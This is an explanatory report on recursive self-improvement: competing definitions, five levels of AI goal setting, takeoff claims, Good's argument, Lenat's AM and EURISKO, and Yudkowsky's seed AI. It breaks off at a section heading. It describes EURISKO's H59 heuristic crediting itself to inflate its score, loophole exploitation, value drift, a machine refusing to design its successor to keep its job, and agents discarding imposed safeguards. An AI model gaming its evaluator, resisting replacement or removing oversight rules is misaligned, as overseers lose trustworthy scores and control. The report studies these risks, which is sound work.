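# Recursive self-improvement by AI agents that set their own goals: definitions and the role of goal setting in takeoff arguments

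## What recursive self-improvement means and what it is for an AI to set its own goals

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system improves AI systems and each gain increases the capacity to make further gains. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". It remained theoretical for decades. By 2026, AI companies were using their current models to do much of the work on their next ones. The term "recursive self-improvement" had spread to company essays, economics papers and the news, and its meaning varied from one source to another.

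The example used throughout is a company with a language model that writes good code. Its engineers put the model in a harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that let a model act as an agent over many steps. They give the agent the job of making the next model better at programming. The agent writes practice problems, edits the training code, starts training runs on the company's chips and reads the results. A test suite scores every version, and the agent keeps the changes that raise the score. Some weeks later the company has a better model. The engineers replace the old model in the harness with the new one and start the job again.

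Parts of this loop already exist. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a 2026 experiment in which an AI system called A-Evolve-Training worked on a language model with 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Over four rounds, it tried different training techniques, used the results to adjust its approach to the next experiments, and modestly raised the model's benchmark scores. This is the first half of the loop, in which an agent improves a model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes the full loop as a future stage in which agents build and train models themselves and each version of the company's Claude models improves the next.

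In the example, people picked programming as the skill to improve and wrote the test suite, and they still decide when the new model replaces the old one. Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ on how much of this work the machine must do itself and on what must improve.

### Definitions that disagree about real cases

In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) collected quotations from six decades and found that writers coined most of the terms in this area and never used them again. "Recursive self-improvement" is one of the few that remained in use, perhaps because it can mean so many things.

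In its broadest sense, recursive self-improvement covers any feedback from AI into AI development. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* includes cases where people still do almost all of the work, and counts both an AI that edits its own files and one that builds an entirely new system. Willison (2026), a programmer, defines the term as AI systems that help train their successors. Economists use it in much the same way. METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, describes simple models of how AI may speed up AI research, from a paper by two of its researchers and seven other economists, and gives forecasting as the reason to care. Forecasters want to know how much faster progress gets, and for that it hardly matters whether people or AI write the code. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) goes further and models the whole research organisation,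 including its staff, as the system that improves. Such a system can come close to a closed loop with many people still inside it, so long as they check and absorb the AI's contributions efficiently.

Under this broad definition, the company's loop counts as recursive self-improvement, and so does its work a few years earlier, when engineers pasted snippets from a chatbot into their training code.

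A definition this wide includes a lot of ordinary technology. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this using the example of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who had planned a system of tools that would help people build better tools. Hanson asked why such changes were not "recursive", and why anyone should reserve the word for changes to mental architecture. Yudkowsky, in *Recursion, Magic*, answered that a mouse isn't recursive enough. He was interested in the part of an improvement that people can reinvest in making the next one, which he expressed as a multiplication factor, k, like that of a chain reaction. If each unit of improvement makes k further units possible, one unit eventually produces a total of 1 + k + k² + … units. If k is 0.5, the total comes to 2 and the process dies out,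 but if k is above 1, the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky put computer tools below 1 because he guessed that a computer makes its user perhaps 10% better at the relevant work. Hanson found that figure absurdly low, even for the work of making better computer tools. A definition of recursive self-improvement can't settle their disagreement about the size of k, because a process can be recursive and still die out.

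Yudkowsky uses the term more narrowly, for a system that improves its own capacity to improve. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* contrasts this with evolution and science. Natural selection produced new species, but those species almost never changed how natural selection works (sexual recombination is one of the rare exceptions). Scientific discoveries lead to more discoveries, but they don't change the brain that makes them. In both cases, a "protected" level does the improving and is not itself improved. A fully recursive AI would have no protected level, because it could redesign the machinery it uses to redesign things.

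The company's new model is better at programming, but whether the loop meets this standard depends on whether the model is also better at making models. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a way to measure this, called a swap test. Researchers give the old and new agents the same starting model and the same budget, have each produce a successor, and compare the successors on tasks that neither agent used for selection. Few researchers do this. Of the 90 studies in the audit that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement, 26 claim that the improver got better and 23 report some comparison relevant to that question, but only four hold both the starting point and the budget equal. Most of these studies have therefore shown a better product without establishing whether the improver also got better.

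Allowing a system to edit the part of itself that makes improvements is no substitute for that evidence. EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat built decades earlier, could rewrite even the rules it used to rewrite its rules, but its progress still stalled.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, using an older scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yampolskiy distinguished three levels: plain self-modification (such as a computer virus that changes its code to avoid detection), "weak" improvement within a fixed method, and "strong" improvement, in which the system gets better at improving itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang place virtually all current language-model agents at the weak level and find no deployed system that has convincingly reached the strong one.

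Anthropic instead defines recursive self-improvement, in an essay by Favaro and Clark, as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and the essay adds that the company is not there yet. The example loop doesn't meet this definition. Neither does Anthropic's own practice, although Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. In his newsletter, which Cunningham quotes, Clark distinguishes a "maximalist" version of recursive self-improvement, where an AI designs its successor on its own, from a "prosaic" one, where the productivity of AI labs speeds up and the speedup compounds. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) draws nearly the same distinction between fully autonomous self-improvement and weak loops that are arguably already at work. Below, "the strong sense" means Clark's maximalist version, in which an AI designs and builds its successor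 without human direction, and not Yampolskiy's "strong".

Of these two demanding definitions, Yudkowsky's concerns what gets better and Anthropic's concerns who does the work, so a case can meet one without meeting the other. An AI that built its successor with no human help would meet Anthropic's definition but not Yudkowsky's if each further step was harder than the last and progress stalled after three generations. A company that used AI to become steadily better at making AI would meet Yudkowsky's definition but not Anthropic's if a person signed off on every change.

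In September 2026, Duan and colleagues in China posted a preprint on "the last AI built by humans" that divides recursive self-improvement into five levels instead of treating it as a yes-or-no question. As Live Science reports it, people lead development at the lower levels. At higher levels, the system finds its own weaknesses and decides how to address them, and eventually it makes "meta-improvements", changes to how it improves itself. *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, an October 2026 paper on robot skills, uses the scale to place its loop at the first three levels and does not claim to reach the fifth. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that the preprint describes a gradual handover, so there may never be an obvious last model that humans built. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, has a stricter definition. In his view, a system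 recursively self-improves only if it can also enhance its own training and hardware and test the result exhaustively in the real world.

The five levels combine two factors in a single scale, who decides what to fix and whether the method of fixing improves. Either can change without the other, and who decides matters more for the question of goals.

### What decides that a change is an improvement

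Someone or something, usually called the evaluator, has to judge whether the new model is better than the old one. The evaluator can be a test suite, a proof checker, a model acting as judge, or a person. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines a system as improving itself when it helps produce a version of itself or its outputs that is better according to some evaluator.

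When an evaluator is faulty, a system can improve by its own measure without getting better at its task. The audit by Chen, Zhu and Zheng describes two cases. In a study of self-play, where a model trains on tasks or opponents of its own making, the model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers, but the model's accuracy on a hidden test did not change. In a robotics study, changes to the robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never completed the task they were meant for.

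The survey's central distinction, based on who controls the evaluator, is between bounded loops, which improve a system against a fixed external evaluator, and open-ended loops, which may also change what counts as better. The company's loop is bounded as long as the agent can't change the test suite, and becomes open-ended if the agent is allowed to rewrite it. In the survey's terms, bounded loops converge, because a fixed test has a top score. Open-ended loops have no fixed standard and can in principle go in any direction. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers study bounded loops.

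Whether a loop is open-ended is a separate question from whether it is supervised. The survey classifies supervision by whether a person reviews each change, people only audit what an automatic signal has approved, or the system validates and applies its changes with no human review. The company could leave its agent alone for a year with a locked test suite, which would make the loop unsupervised but bounded. It could also let the agent propose new tests and have an engineer approve every one, so that the loop is open-ended but supervised. Few systems in the literature run with no human review, and according to the survey, the stakes are highest for those that also rewrite their own definition of "better".

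*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) makes a related distinction for machines that learn physical skills. Most updates use the existing improvement mechanism, but a "meta-level" update changes that mechanism (for example, its objective, curriculum or rule for selecting changes) and keeps the new version for later rounds.

However, as Chen, Wang and Qu point out, the survey's grid takes the objective as given. It records where an improvement lands and who checks it, but not whether the current criterion is still the right one or who gets to decide that.

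### Five levels of goal setting

A self-set goal is one that the AI system chooses and no person specified. Such a goal can be as small as rereading a log file or as large as the purpose of the whole project, and arguments about AI that "sets its own goals" often switch from one kind to the other. The five levels below are ordered from least to most by how much people leave to the system. This classification was made for this report and combines distinctions from several works.

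| Level | What the agent chooses | Example in the company's loop |
|---|---|---|
| Next step | What to do now, within a given experiment | A training run crashes, and the agent inspects the data before it touches the code |
| Practice task | The problems from which the model learns | The agent writes programming puzzles aimed at the model's most frequent mistakes |
| Research direction | Which problem is worth working on | The agent stops collecting training data and spends the month on the model's memory |
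| Criterion of "better" | How to score a change | The agent rewrites the test suite so that it also rewards short, readable code |
| Final aim | What the improvement is for | The agent builds a successor to serve an end that nobody at the company gave it |

AI systems already set their own goals at the lower levels. Any agent that works for more than a few minutes picks its own next steps, and Anthropic describes day-to-day research as largely a chain of such decisions. In self-play, the system also sets its own practice tasks. In one "zero-data" form, a base model starts with no training examples and invents every problem it learns from.

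AI companies in 2026 describe setting the research direction as the human contribution. Favaro and Clark describe how an employee's work changes with seniority, from carrying out tasks someone else specified, to finding a way to reach a given goal, to deciding which problems deserve attention, which is called direction-setting. Direction-setting requires research taste, the ability to pick experiments and directions that turn out to be worthwhile. The survey by Chen, Wang and Qu finds two problems within direction-setting. One is verification, which a better evaluator helps with. The other, which comes earlier, is choosing what to evaluate. For example, a perfect test suite for programming would not reveal that programming was the wrong thing to work on.

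At the level of the criterion, the agent decides what counts as its own success. The audit calls this "criterion change" and treats it as separate from an update to the model or to the improver. One study can make several of these changes at once. If an agent in the company's loop edits the training code and the test suite in the same week, a higher score afterwards is hard to interpret, because it could reflect a better model or an easier test.

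The final aim is the awkward rung because an AI could end up with a new one without making anything like a choice. *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky's 2008 summary of his views, describes one way this could happen. An AI that improves itself haphazardly makes changes that are improvements on balance, but some of them also shift its values slightly. He calls this "drift", which fits poorly with the idea of a goal that the system *sets*. The outcome still belongs on this rung because the system then pursues an aim that no person specified.

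Some writers consider it decisive whether an AI modifies itself or builds a successor. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* calls the first form "hard" and the second "easy", and holds that only the easy form risks misalignment, meaning goals at odds with those the builder intended. Only that form produces a second agent, which could have different goals. But if self-modification can shift values, as Yudkowsky supposed in his scenario, an AI that edits itself runs the same risk relative to its own earlier goals. For the ladder, it makes little difference whether the new goal appears in a successor or in the edited original.

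A system need not reach these levels in order. A self-play program may invent all its practice tasks without influencing the direction of research at all. An agent's values could drift even if it only follows other people's research plans.

### Choosing a subgoal and choosing the aim

The researcher Zitong Yang describes full autonomy in Der Spiegel (2026). A truly self-learning system, he says, would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would break that into smaller tasks itself. He says today's models cannot do this and that people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve.

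Yang's imagined system would set thousands of goals, all of them subgoals of an aim that a person chose. Philosophers and AI theorists call such goals instrumental, meaning that an agent adopts them because they help with some other goal and has no reason to keep them once they stop helping. Improving one's own capabilities is an instrumental goal for many purposes, as Yudkowsky noted in the debate with Hanson. An agent that decides to make itself smarter to finish its assigned work has therefore set itself a goal without changing the aim it was given.

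This distinction matters because recursive self-improvement, even in the strong sense, does not require an AI to choose its own purpose. An AI could design and build its successor without help, choosing every experiment along the way, while pursuing a purpose that its makers wrote down. The evidence that AI "sets its own goals" concerns the choice of the next experiment, but people who hear the phrase may picture a machine with purposes of its own.

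The line between choosing subgoals and choosing the criterion for success is less clear in practice, because aims are usually vague. "Make the next model better at programming" leaves open whether better means faster code, safer code or code that people can read. If the engineers supply a test suite, they have answered that question. If they don't, the agent has to answer it before it can work, and it then chooses the criterion as well as the subgoals. "Develop a superintelligence" is far vaguer. Whoever breaks that instruction into parts decides which abilities count as intelligence and which can wait, and so decides much of what the builders cared about or forgot to mention.

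### Takeoff, and three claims about self-set goals

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. "Fast" and "slow" describe how long this takes, but writers draw the line between them in very different places. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an economic test in 2018 (reproduced by Cunningham). By this test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. In 2008, Hanson estimated that the world economy doubled about every 15 years, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be an upheaval. Yudkowsky discussed a rise that takes a week, but thought his argument would still hold if it took two years.

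Recursive self-improvement could lead to takeoff but does not guarantee it. *From AGI to ASI* says the process may stall fairly soon, partly because feedback and evaluation methods may not scale fast enough at the quality required. It adds that physical work, such as making better chips, cannot speed up without limit. Some theorists consider what software could do alone. They use the term "software intelligence explosion" for accelerating progress that comes from better algorithms while the stock of computer chips stays fixed.

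Three claims connect takeoff with the choice of goals.

An agent that set its own goals would remove a human delay from the company's loop, where training and testing run at machine speed but people decide what to try next. Suppose a round takes ten days of machine work and two days of human deliberation. If the agent took over the deliberation and decided almost instantly, the round would shrink from twelve days to ten. If better models had already cut the machine work to one day, the same change would shrink the round from three days to one, making the loop three times as fast. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* uses τ for the whole delay between a gain in capability and its return as faster research. The speed claim is that human choice of goals is a part of τ that matters more as everything else gets faster. Anthropic describes the end point as a world where available computing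 power, or the speed of finding more efficient methods, sets the pace of AI development.

Self-set goals would also let improvement continue after a fixed target runs out. Once the company's model passes every problem in the test suite, the score cannot rise, and the agent can no longer use it to tell a good change from a useless one. Engineers can write a harder suite, but the model will exhaust that too. The continuation claim is that an agent which invents its own practice tasks, picks new directions or revises the criterion can keep improving beyond the targets its makers thought of. This claim is about how far the loop goes, so it could hold even if the loop ran no faster than before.

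The control claim is that whoever sets the goals decides whom the gains serve. While the company writes the test suite and picks the direction, it influences what each new model is good for. If the agent takes over those choices, the company depends on it to choose as its makers would have wanted, and each model passes its choices on to the next. Favaro and Clark write that the occasional misalignment in today's models could compound as they build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood" until people lose control. In Yudkowsky's version, the drift ends when the AI becomes capable enough to guarantee that further changes leave its values intact, and those values then stay fixed permanently, whatever they have become.

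## 1965 to 1984: Good's argument and a program that chose its own tasks

The claims about speed, continuation and control all take for granted that a machine able to improve machines will go on doing so. The classic argument for this fills a few sentences of a long paper that is mostly about the brain. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He then reasons:

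- Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
- An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
- There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
- So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

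The proviso is peculiar because Good expects the machine itself to supply the method of control, which works only if the machine is already willing to help us. He doesn't explain how to make it docile, beyond expecting that people will teach it much as they teach a child, with positive and negative reinforcement. He values the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the economist John Maynard Keynes's estimated worth to the world, but is unsure whether that value is positive or negative. Yet the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and Good thinks it more probable than not that someone will build one within the twentieth century.

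The passage is elegant, but it is not the "simple and elegant proof" that an article on Gizmodo calls it. A machine that could design better machines might not do so, and a series of better machines might not amount to an explosion.

### Who asks for the better machine

Good had stated the idea before 1965, in versions where people assign the design work. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, has people put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, has them teach the machine how it is built and then ask it for a larger and more economical design. The 1965 version leaves out this request, and the explosion follows from the machine's ability to design better machines.

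In the early versions, the machine may choose any number of subgoals, but people set its final aim. The 1959 report leaves open whether the intelligence explosion leads to utopia or extermination, and says the important thing is to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, traces both the intelligence explosion and the need for human-friendly goals to that report.

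Good mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. His answer, in both 1962 and 1965, is to let such a machine improve itself instead, by growing or acquiring new equipment. Improvement can then continue, but the machine is now acting for its own benefit, and it is hard to see why a machine with that motive would also be docile. The 1965 paper doesn't connect its remarks about this machine and about docility.

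### From "better" to "explosion"

If the machine is willing to design a successor, Good's premises support a chain of successors. If people built the first machine, and it designs better than they do, it should be able to improve on their best design, which is itself. The second machine designs better than the first, so it can improve on the first machine's best design, and so on. This shows that each machine is better than the last, but it doesn't establish how much better or how long each design takes.

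The gains could halve each time and shrink toward zero, as in Yudkowsky's example with k at 0.5. The table shows three other possible sequences of gains, using made-up numbers. Good's premises are true in all four cases.

| Gain per generation | Design time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points every time | One year | Steady growth, no explosion |
| 10% of the current level every time | One year | Exponential growth, doubling about every seven years |
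| 10% of the current level every time | One year, then half as long each time | Unlimited growth within two years |

The argument therefore needs the further assumption that returns do not shrink, meaning that each machine's gain in design ability at least makes up for the greater difficulty of the next design. Economists have since built growth models around this condition. Good came closest to discussing it in 1962, when he asked whether machine intelligence has a "ceiling" and thought it "odds on" that there is none. But the lack of a ceiling would not be enough for an explosion. If successive gains are 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total has no ceiling, but it takes 83 generations to reach 5 and 12,367 to reach 10. That growth would not be "explosive" in Good's sense of far faster than any science has ever developed.

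Good's reasons for optimism concern the first machine more than its successors. He thought the hard part was matching the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Matching a baby's would then cost many times more, and matching a baby Newton's only a small percentage more than that. In 1965 he guessed that if an ordinary human-level machine were possible, doubling the cost would probably make it ultraintelligent. These guesses concern how much extra hardware would improve a machine near the human level. He also acknowledged that they might be wrong, because a brain above a certain size might run into problems of organisation it could not overcome, as firms and countries can. But he found other explanations of the limits of human brains more acceptable.

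### AM and its agenda

Nobody could test Good's argument in 1965. About a decade later Douglas Lenat, then a doctoral student at Stanford, built a program that chose its own research tasks. He went on to build its successor, EURISKO. Neither program was close to ultraintelligent, but they give an early look at what happens to the returns.

*AM* (Lenat, 1976) describes a program that explored elementary mathematics with no theorem to prove. Lenat had looked for a field whose activities had no specific goal. The program, also called AM, started with 115 concepts from set theory, such as "union" and "equality", and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding and judging new ideas. Each concept had a couple of dozen slots for information such as its definition, examples, generalisations and worth, and most of the slots were blank. AM only picked a slot and tried to fill or check it, which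 sometimes led it to create a new concept with more blank slots.

Lenat estimated that about 4,000 blank slots were available at any moment, of which a typical observer would accept perhaps six as sensible choices. AM narrowed them down with an agenda, a list of proposed tasks in order of priority. A task got onto the agenda only if some heuristic proposed it and gave a reason with a numerical rating. One formula then set the priority:

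priority = R × (0.2 × worth of the action + 0.3 × worth of the slot + 0.5 × worth of the concept)

R is the square root of the sum of the reasons' squared ratings, divided by 1,000 and capped at 1. In Lenat's example, the task is to check the examples of prime numbers, and its four reasons are rated 200, 300, 200 and 500, which gives R = 0.648. The worths are 100 for checking, 700 for the examples slot and 800 for primes, so the bracketed term comes to 630 and the priority to 408. AM always took the task with the highest priority unless the user stepped in. The priority also determined how much computing time the task got, which was about 41 seconds for a score of 408.

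Lenat described AM's "sole aim" as maximising the interestingness of its activities. He wrote the formula and the rules that rated each reason, and AM couldn't write new rating rules. But the worth of each concept changed as the program ran, so AM's results altered the order of its later tasks.

One part of a run shows this feedback. By task 65, AM had numbers and multiplication, and had just defined the divisors of a number. It collected 26 examples, such as 1, 2, 3 and 6 for the number 6. A heuristic for examining extreme cases then generated task 66, a search for numbers with very few divisors. AM found no numbers with zero divisors, only the number 1 with one, 24 numbers with two and 11 with three. All the numbers with three divisors were perfect squares (49, for example, has 1, 7 and 49), so AM examined their square roots in task 67. Every square root had exactly two divisors. AM put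 the probability of a coincidence below one in a thousand and raised the worth of "numbers with two divisors" from 100 to 600. The human user then named these numbers primes.

For any task about primes, that rise adds 250 to the bracket in the formula. If the reasons for the task are as strong as those in Lenat's example, its priority rises by 162. Over the next forty or so tasks, AM conjectured that every number above 1 can be written as a product of primes in only one way, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The second is Goldbach's conjecture, which AM's output labelled "cute but useless".

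Lenat edited these transcripts to make them easier to read. He touched up the wording, left out tasks that led elsewhere, and translated AM's definition of primes into familiar terms. Readers therefore recognise more number theory in the transcripts than the program represented.

Lenat also tried alternating the top task with a randomly chosen one. This slowed AM by a factor of two, as one would expect if the random tasks, half of the total, contributed nothing. He added that the change destroyed AM's credibility as a rational researcher.

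AM grew to about 300 concepts before it ran out of time and memory, and its performance got worse the further it moved from its starting concepts. At task 106 it printed a warning that nothing on the agenda had an interestingness above 200.

### EURISKO and heuristics that rewrite heuristics

Lenat's first explanation was that AM's heuristics had not kept up with its changing concepts. AM was using rules suited to sets to work on numbers, and it rarely came up with good new rules. The obvious remedy was to have the program explore heuristics as it explored sets and numbers. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that this was much harder than he expected.

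EURISKO stored each heuristic in the same format it used for concepts such as numbers and warships, with slots for the heuristic's conditions, actions, record and worth on a scale from 0 to 1,000. A heuristic for generalising concepts could therefore generalise other heuristics, or itself. The program had a separate agenda for each broad topic, such as games or number theory. It chose a topic, then a task from that topic's agenda, then the heuristics to run on the task. When a user made a request, the program added it to an agenda as a task with very high priority.

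Lenat traces one cycle involving a heuristic labelled H12. H12 had often succeeded, and another heuristic recommended generalising anything that often succeeded, so generalising H12 became a task. When the task reached the top of the agenda, a third heuristic found that H12's first test of relevance joined its conditions with AND, and made a copy that used OR. The copy passed this test much more often but was truly relevant no more often than H12. EURISKO deleted the copy and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One forbade replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, and another forbade changing the main connective in any slot. Most of these rules were bound to be too sweeping, so EURISKO gave each only some chance of being followed and recorded how it performed. The rule about AND and OR became permanent, as did a variant of one other rule.

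This is recursive in the narrow sense, since the rules for making rules changed in response to their own failures. The cycle produced a warning against one bad edit.

### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules ran to more than a hundred pages, each ship had about 50 parameters, and a fleet could have up to 100 ships. EURISKO designed fleets, simulated battles between them and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. Lenat entered the resulting fleet in the 1981 national tournament and won, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before.

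Most other players brought about 20 huge ships with enormous guns. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical exchange of fire it lost 15 ships and sank 5, leaving 81 against 15, and it destroyed the rest within a few more rounds. The fleet also included a tiny ship that almost nothing could hit. The idea came from a simulation in which one side's only survivor was a lifeboat that the other side kept missing. In the final, Lenat's opponent surrendered without a fight after Lenat explained that if EURISKO's side were losing, it could leave this one ship at the front, repair all the others and start again.

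Many of the program's ideas exploited loopholes in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat conceded that little of this would apply to real naval design, but his goal was to win the tournament.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships. Many of its old designs were illegal or useless under the new rules, but most of its general heuristics still held, including one that favoured solutions near, but not at, an extreme. This is the best evidence that EURISKO itself had improved along with its fleet designs. A proper test would have needed a second search in 1982 that started without the previous year's heuristics, and Lenat doesn't describe one.

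Lenat reports that he typed in 146 concepts for the game, supplied a starting fleet and selected the topic of games with a cursor. The search took 1,300 hours of computing time. About every 12 hours he reviewed the results, deleted heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he "understood and liked", so the worth scores partly reflected his own taste. He credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO, and said neither could have won alone. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs, while he recognised the value of some that it had underrated and caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of time.

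### The heuristic that took the credit

EURISKO kept two scores for many concepts. For the energy gun, a weapon in the game, one score recorded how useful the gun was on a ship. It fell from 500 to 100 as simulated fleets with energy guns kept losing to well-armoured ones. The other score recorded how useful the concept had been to EURISKO's own research. It fell from 500 to 400 after attempts to draw analogies with other weapons failed. Simulated battles provided a check on the first score, but the second depended on the program's own records of which steps had led to which results.

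One of the first heuristics EURISKO wrote, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999, nearly the maximum. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but couldn't see what was so good about it. They watched it run and found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a conjecture with high worth.

EURISKO produced variants and kept those that scored well, so a rule that raised its own score would do well whether or not it helped with anything else. H59 could therefore arise without any intention to cheat. The same process had found the loopholes in Traveller, but the tournament used the same rules as the simulator, so exploiting those loopholes won real matches. H59 exploited only EURISKO's bookkeeping, and its high score did not reflect success at any other task.

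EURISKO's rules had full access to its code, including any safeguard Lenat wrote in the ordinary way. To get scores he could trust, he had to set aside a small layer of code that the rest of the system couldn't modify. This made EURISKO less recursive by the standard of Yudkowsky, who later described a fully recursive AI as one with no protected level.

In another episode, an experiment produced the heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. This heuristic was itself machine-made and was one of the first that EURISKO deleted, which Lenat calls lucky.

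### Why progress stalled

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown repeat the early diagnosis that AM was limited because it couldn't discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. In his own 1983 paper, Lenat asks why AM had worked at all. AM defined each concept with a short program in the language Lisp and made new concepts by altering that program. For example, the definition of "a set of sets" took two lines, and replacing "set" with "list" produces a definition of a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Lisp and mathematics are so closely related that small changes to short programs often produced real mathematics. In Lenat's description, AM was exploring a space of small Lisp programs, and its success begins to look like a fluke.

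As AM built new concepts out of existing ones, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same small changes rarely produced anything useful. Heuristics were harder to change usefully from the start, since many had conditions or actions more than a page long. When Lenat first applied AM's heuristics to one another, the results were terrible "time after time".

His solution was to change the language. Over six years he split the conditions and actions of heuristics into many specialised slots, until the average piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to 3, and EURISKO began to produce good heuristics. To keep producing them, the program needed on average one new type of slot for every seven heuristics it found. After about 500 hours on mathematics and a thousand candidate concepts, it had 11 valuable new heuristics, none of them both powerful and specific to mathematics.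 Its attempts to modify its own control code, the most recursive thing it did, always caused bugs.

Good's argument leaves out this case. Each new concept gave AM more to build with but also made the next useful concept harder to reach, and the second effect was stronger. The two programs show that a system can satisfy "each version can improve on the last" for a while and still gradually stop making progress. They were small and ran on the computers of their day, so they can't establish that self-improvement always goes this way.

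Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, wrote that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines close, but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed. He credited Lenat with trying to explain what went wrong, which he considered a novelty in a field that usually didn't re-examine its projects. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success because it behaved in new and interesting ways, but a methodological failure because nobody ran follow-up studies to find out what caused its successes and failures. Lenat's account is plausible but doesn't fully answer this criticism. He admitted that it was circular, because he had drawn his criteria for a suitable field from the same runs he used them to explain, and he said only new applications of EURISKO could test them.

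The stall also bears on the continuation claim. AM always had goals, because every new concept came with blank slots to fill, but it ran short of ways to tell which goals were worth pursuing. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat calls heuristics "compiled hindsight", meaning that they sum up what has worked before, and in a new field nothing has worked yet. Of the remedies he considered for AM, he thought the most powerful and plausible were a new language that could again express the important ideas briefly and a good way of working with a human expert. He noted that the second was less useful for EURISKO, because the fields it explored were so new that they had no experts.

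## 2001 to 2016: Why a self-improving machine was expected to adopt goals nobody gave it

Lenat wrote AM's criteria for interesting ideas into the program, and Good never explained why an ultraintelligent machine would design a better one. From 2001 onwards, several writers argued that a machine would have reason to improve itself even if nobody asked it to. A more capable agent is better at achieving almost anything, so an agent with almost any goal has grounds to improve itself. A machine given one goal by people would therefore adopt others, including self-improvement.

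### Seed AI

A "seed AI" is a program written by people to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) gives such a program full access to its own source code. An early version might only mutate bits of code blindly, while a mature one could change any byte of memory it can read. Yudkowsky expected human programmers to do nearly all of the improving at first, with the AI's share growing as it became more intelligent.

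Seed AI was supposed to be a program built to improve itself. According to the Alignment Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *Recursive Self-Improvement*, neural networks would have a harder time improving themselves because they weren't designed for it. The entry says the same of Cyc, Lenat's later project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. The language models in today's self-improvement loops are neural networks. They improve by writing the code and data that train the next model, rather than by reading and rewriting their own parameters as a seed AI would.

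A program that can change any of its code can also change its goals, but Yudkowsky thought it was easy to see why it usually wouldn't. The AI judges every action, including adopting a new goal, by the effect it expects on its current goals. An AI that wants people to be safe can predict that it would do less for their safety if it stopped wanting that, so it has no reason to stop.

The same reasoning made Yudkowsky sceptical of rules that programmers impose from outside. If someone deletes the AI's fast sorting algorithm, the AI will eventually reinvent it, because it still needs to sort things. But if programmers add a rule that serves none of the AI's goals, the AI has no reason to keep the rule when it next rewrites itself. Suppose engineers at the company that uses an agent to improve its next model forbid the agent to edit the test suite. On his view, the ban lasts only while the agent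 can't remove it or has some goal that the ban serves.

He also noticed that some subgoals are "convergent", meaning they turn up under many different final goals. He thought designers could use three of these (self-enhancement, curiosity, and something that works like a human sense of beauty) but should avoid two others, preserving the AI's current goals and turning all available matter into computers. The last of these appears in a story that Yudkowsky recalled hearing from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, and it converts the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone.

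Yudkowsky did not think convergent subgoals were a fatal problem. A subgoal is desirable only because it serves another goal, so an AI that cared about people would not destroy them to gain computing power. Some goals also don't produce the usual subgoals. An AI that wants to shut itself down will not seek survival, and an AI with a task that needs no upkeep once finished has no further use for its own existence after finishing it.

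In his account, even survival matters to a typical goal-seeking AI only as a way to ensure that the future contains a capable agent with the same goals. That agent need not be the AI itself, and a newcomer from the star Aldebaran would do just as well if it had the right goals. This removes much of the difference between editing oneself and building a successor, since either would serve the AI equally well if the goals carried over.

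### From a chess robot to the basic drives

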